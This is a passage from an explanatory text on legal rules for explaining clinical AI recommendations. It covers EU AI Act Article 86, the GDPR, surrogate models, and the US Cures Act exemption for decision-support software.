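A surrogate might satisfy Article 86 more easily than the GDPR ruling, because the article covers the system's role and the decision's main elements, not the procedure the model applied. If a doctor relied on a complementary rule, that rule could be one of the main elements. The article's wording does not settle either point, however, and presenting either kind of rule as the model's own reasoning would hardly be "clear and meaningful". Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, observes that neither the GDPR nor the AI Act specifies what a meaningful explanation requires in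 clinical practice. A hospital that keeps a report like the one above would at least have its evidence ready.

### Decision support in the United States

US law addresses explanations through medical device regulation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals is not a device, so its maker does not need review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must, among other conditions, let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify, no matter how good its explanations are.

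This condition gives patients no right to an explanation, and software that fails it may still be lawful as a regulated device. The FDA's 2022 guidance, since revised, recommended a plain-language summary of the software's logic, data and validation results. That suggests a general description can help meet the condition, but the Act does not define "basis" or mention surrogates. If a surrogate names the wrong variable, the doctor would not be reviewing the actual basis for the recommendation. It is unsettled whether a surrogate with high tested fidelity would meet the condition, so a developer who depends on the exemption has a strong reason to choose a readable model.
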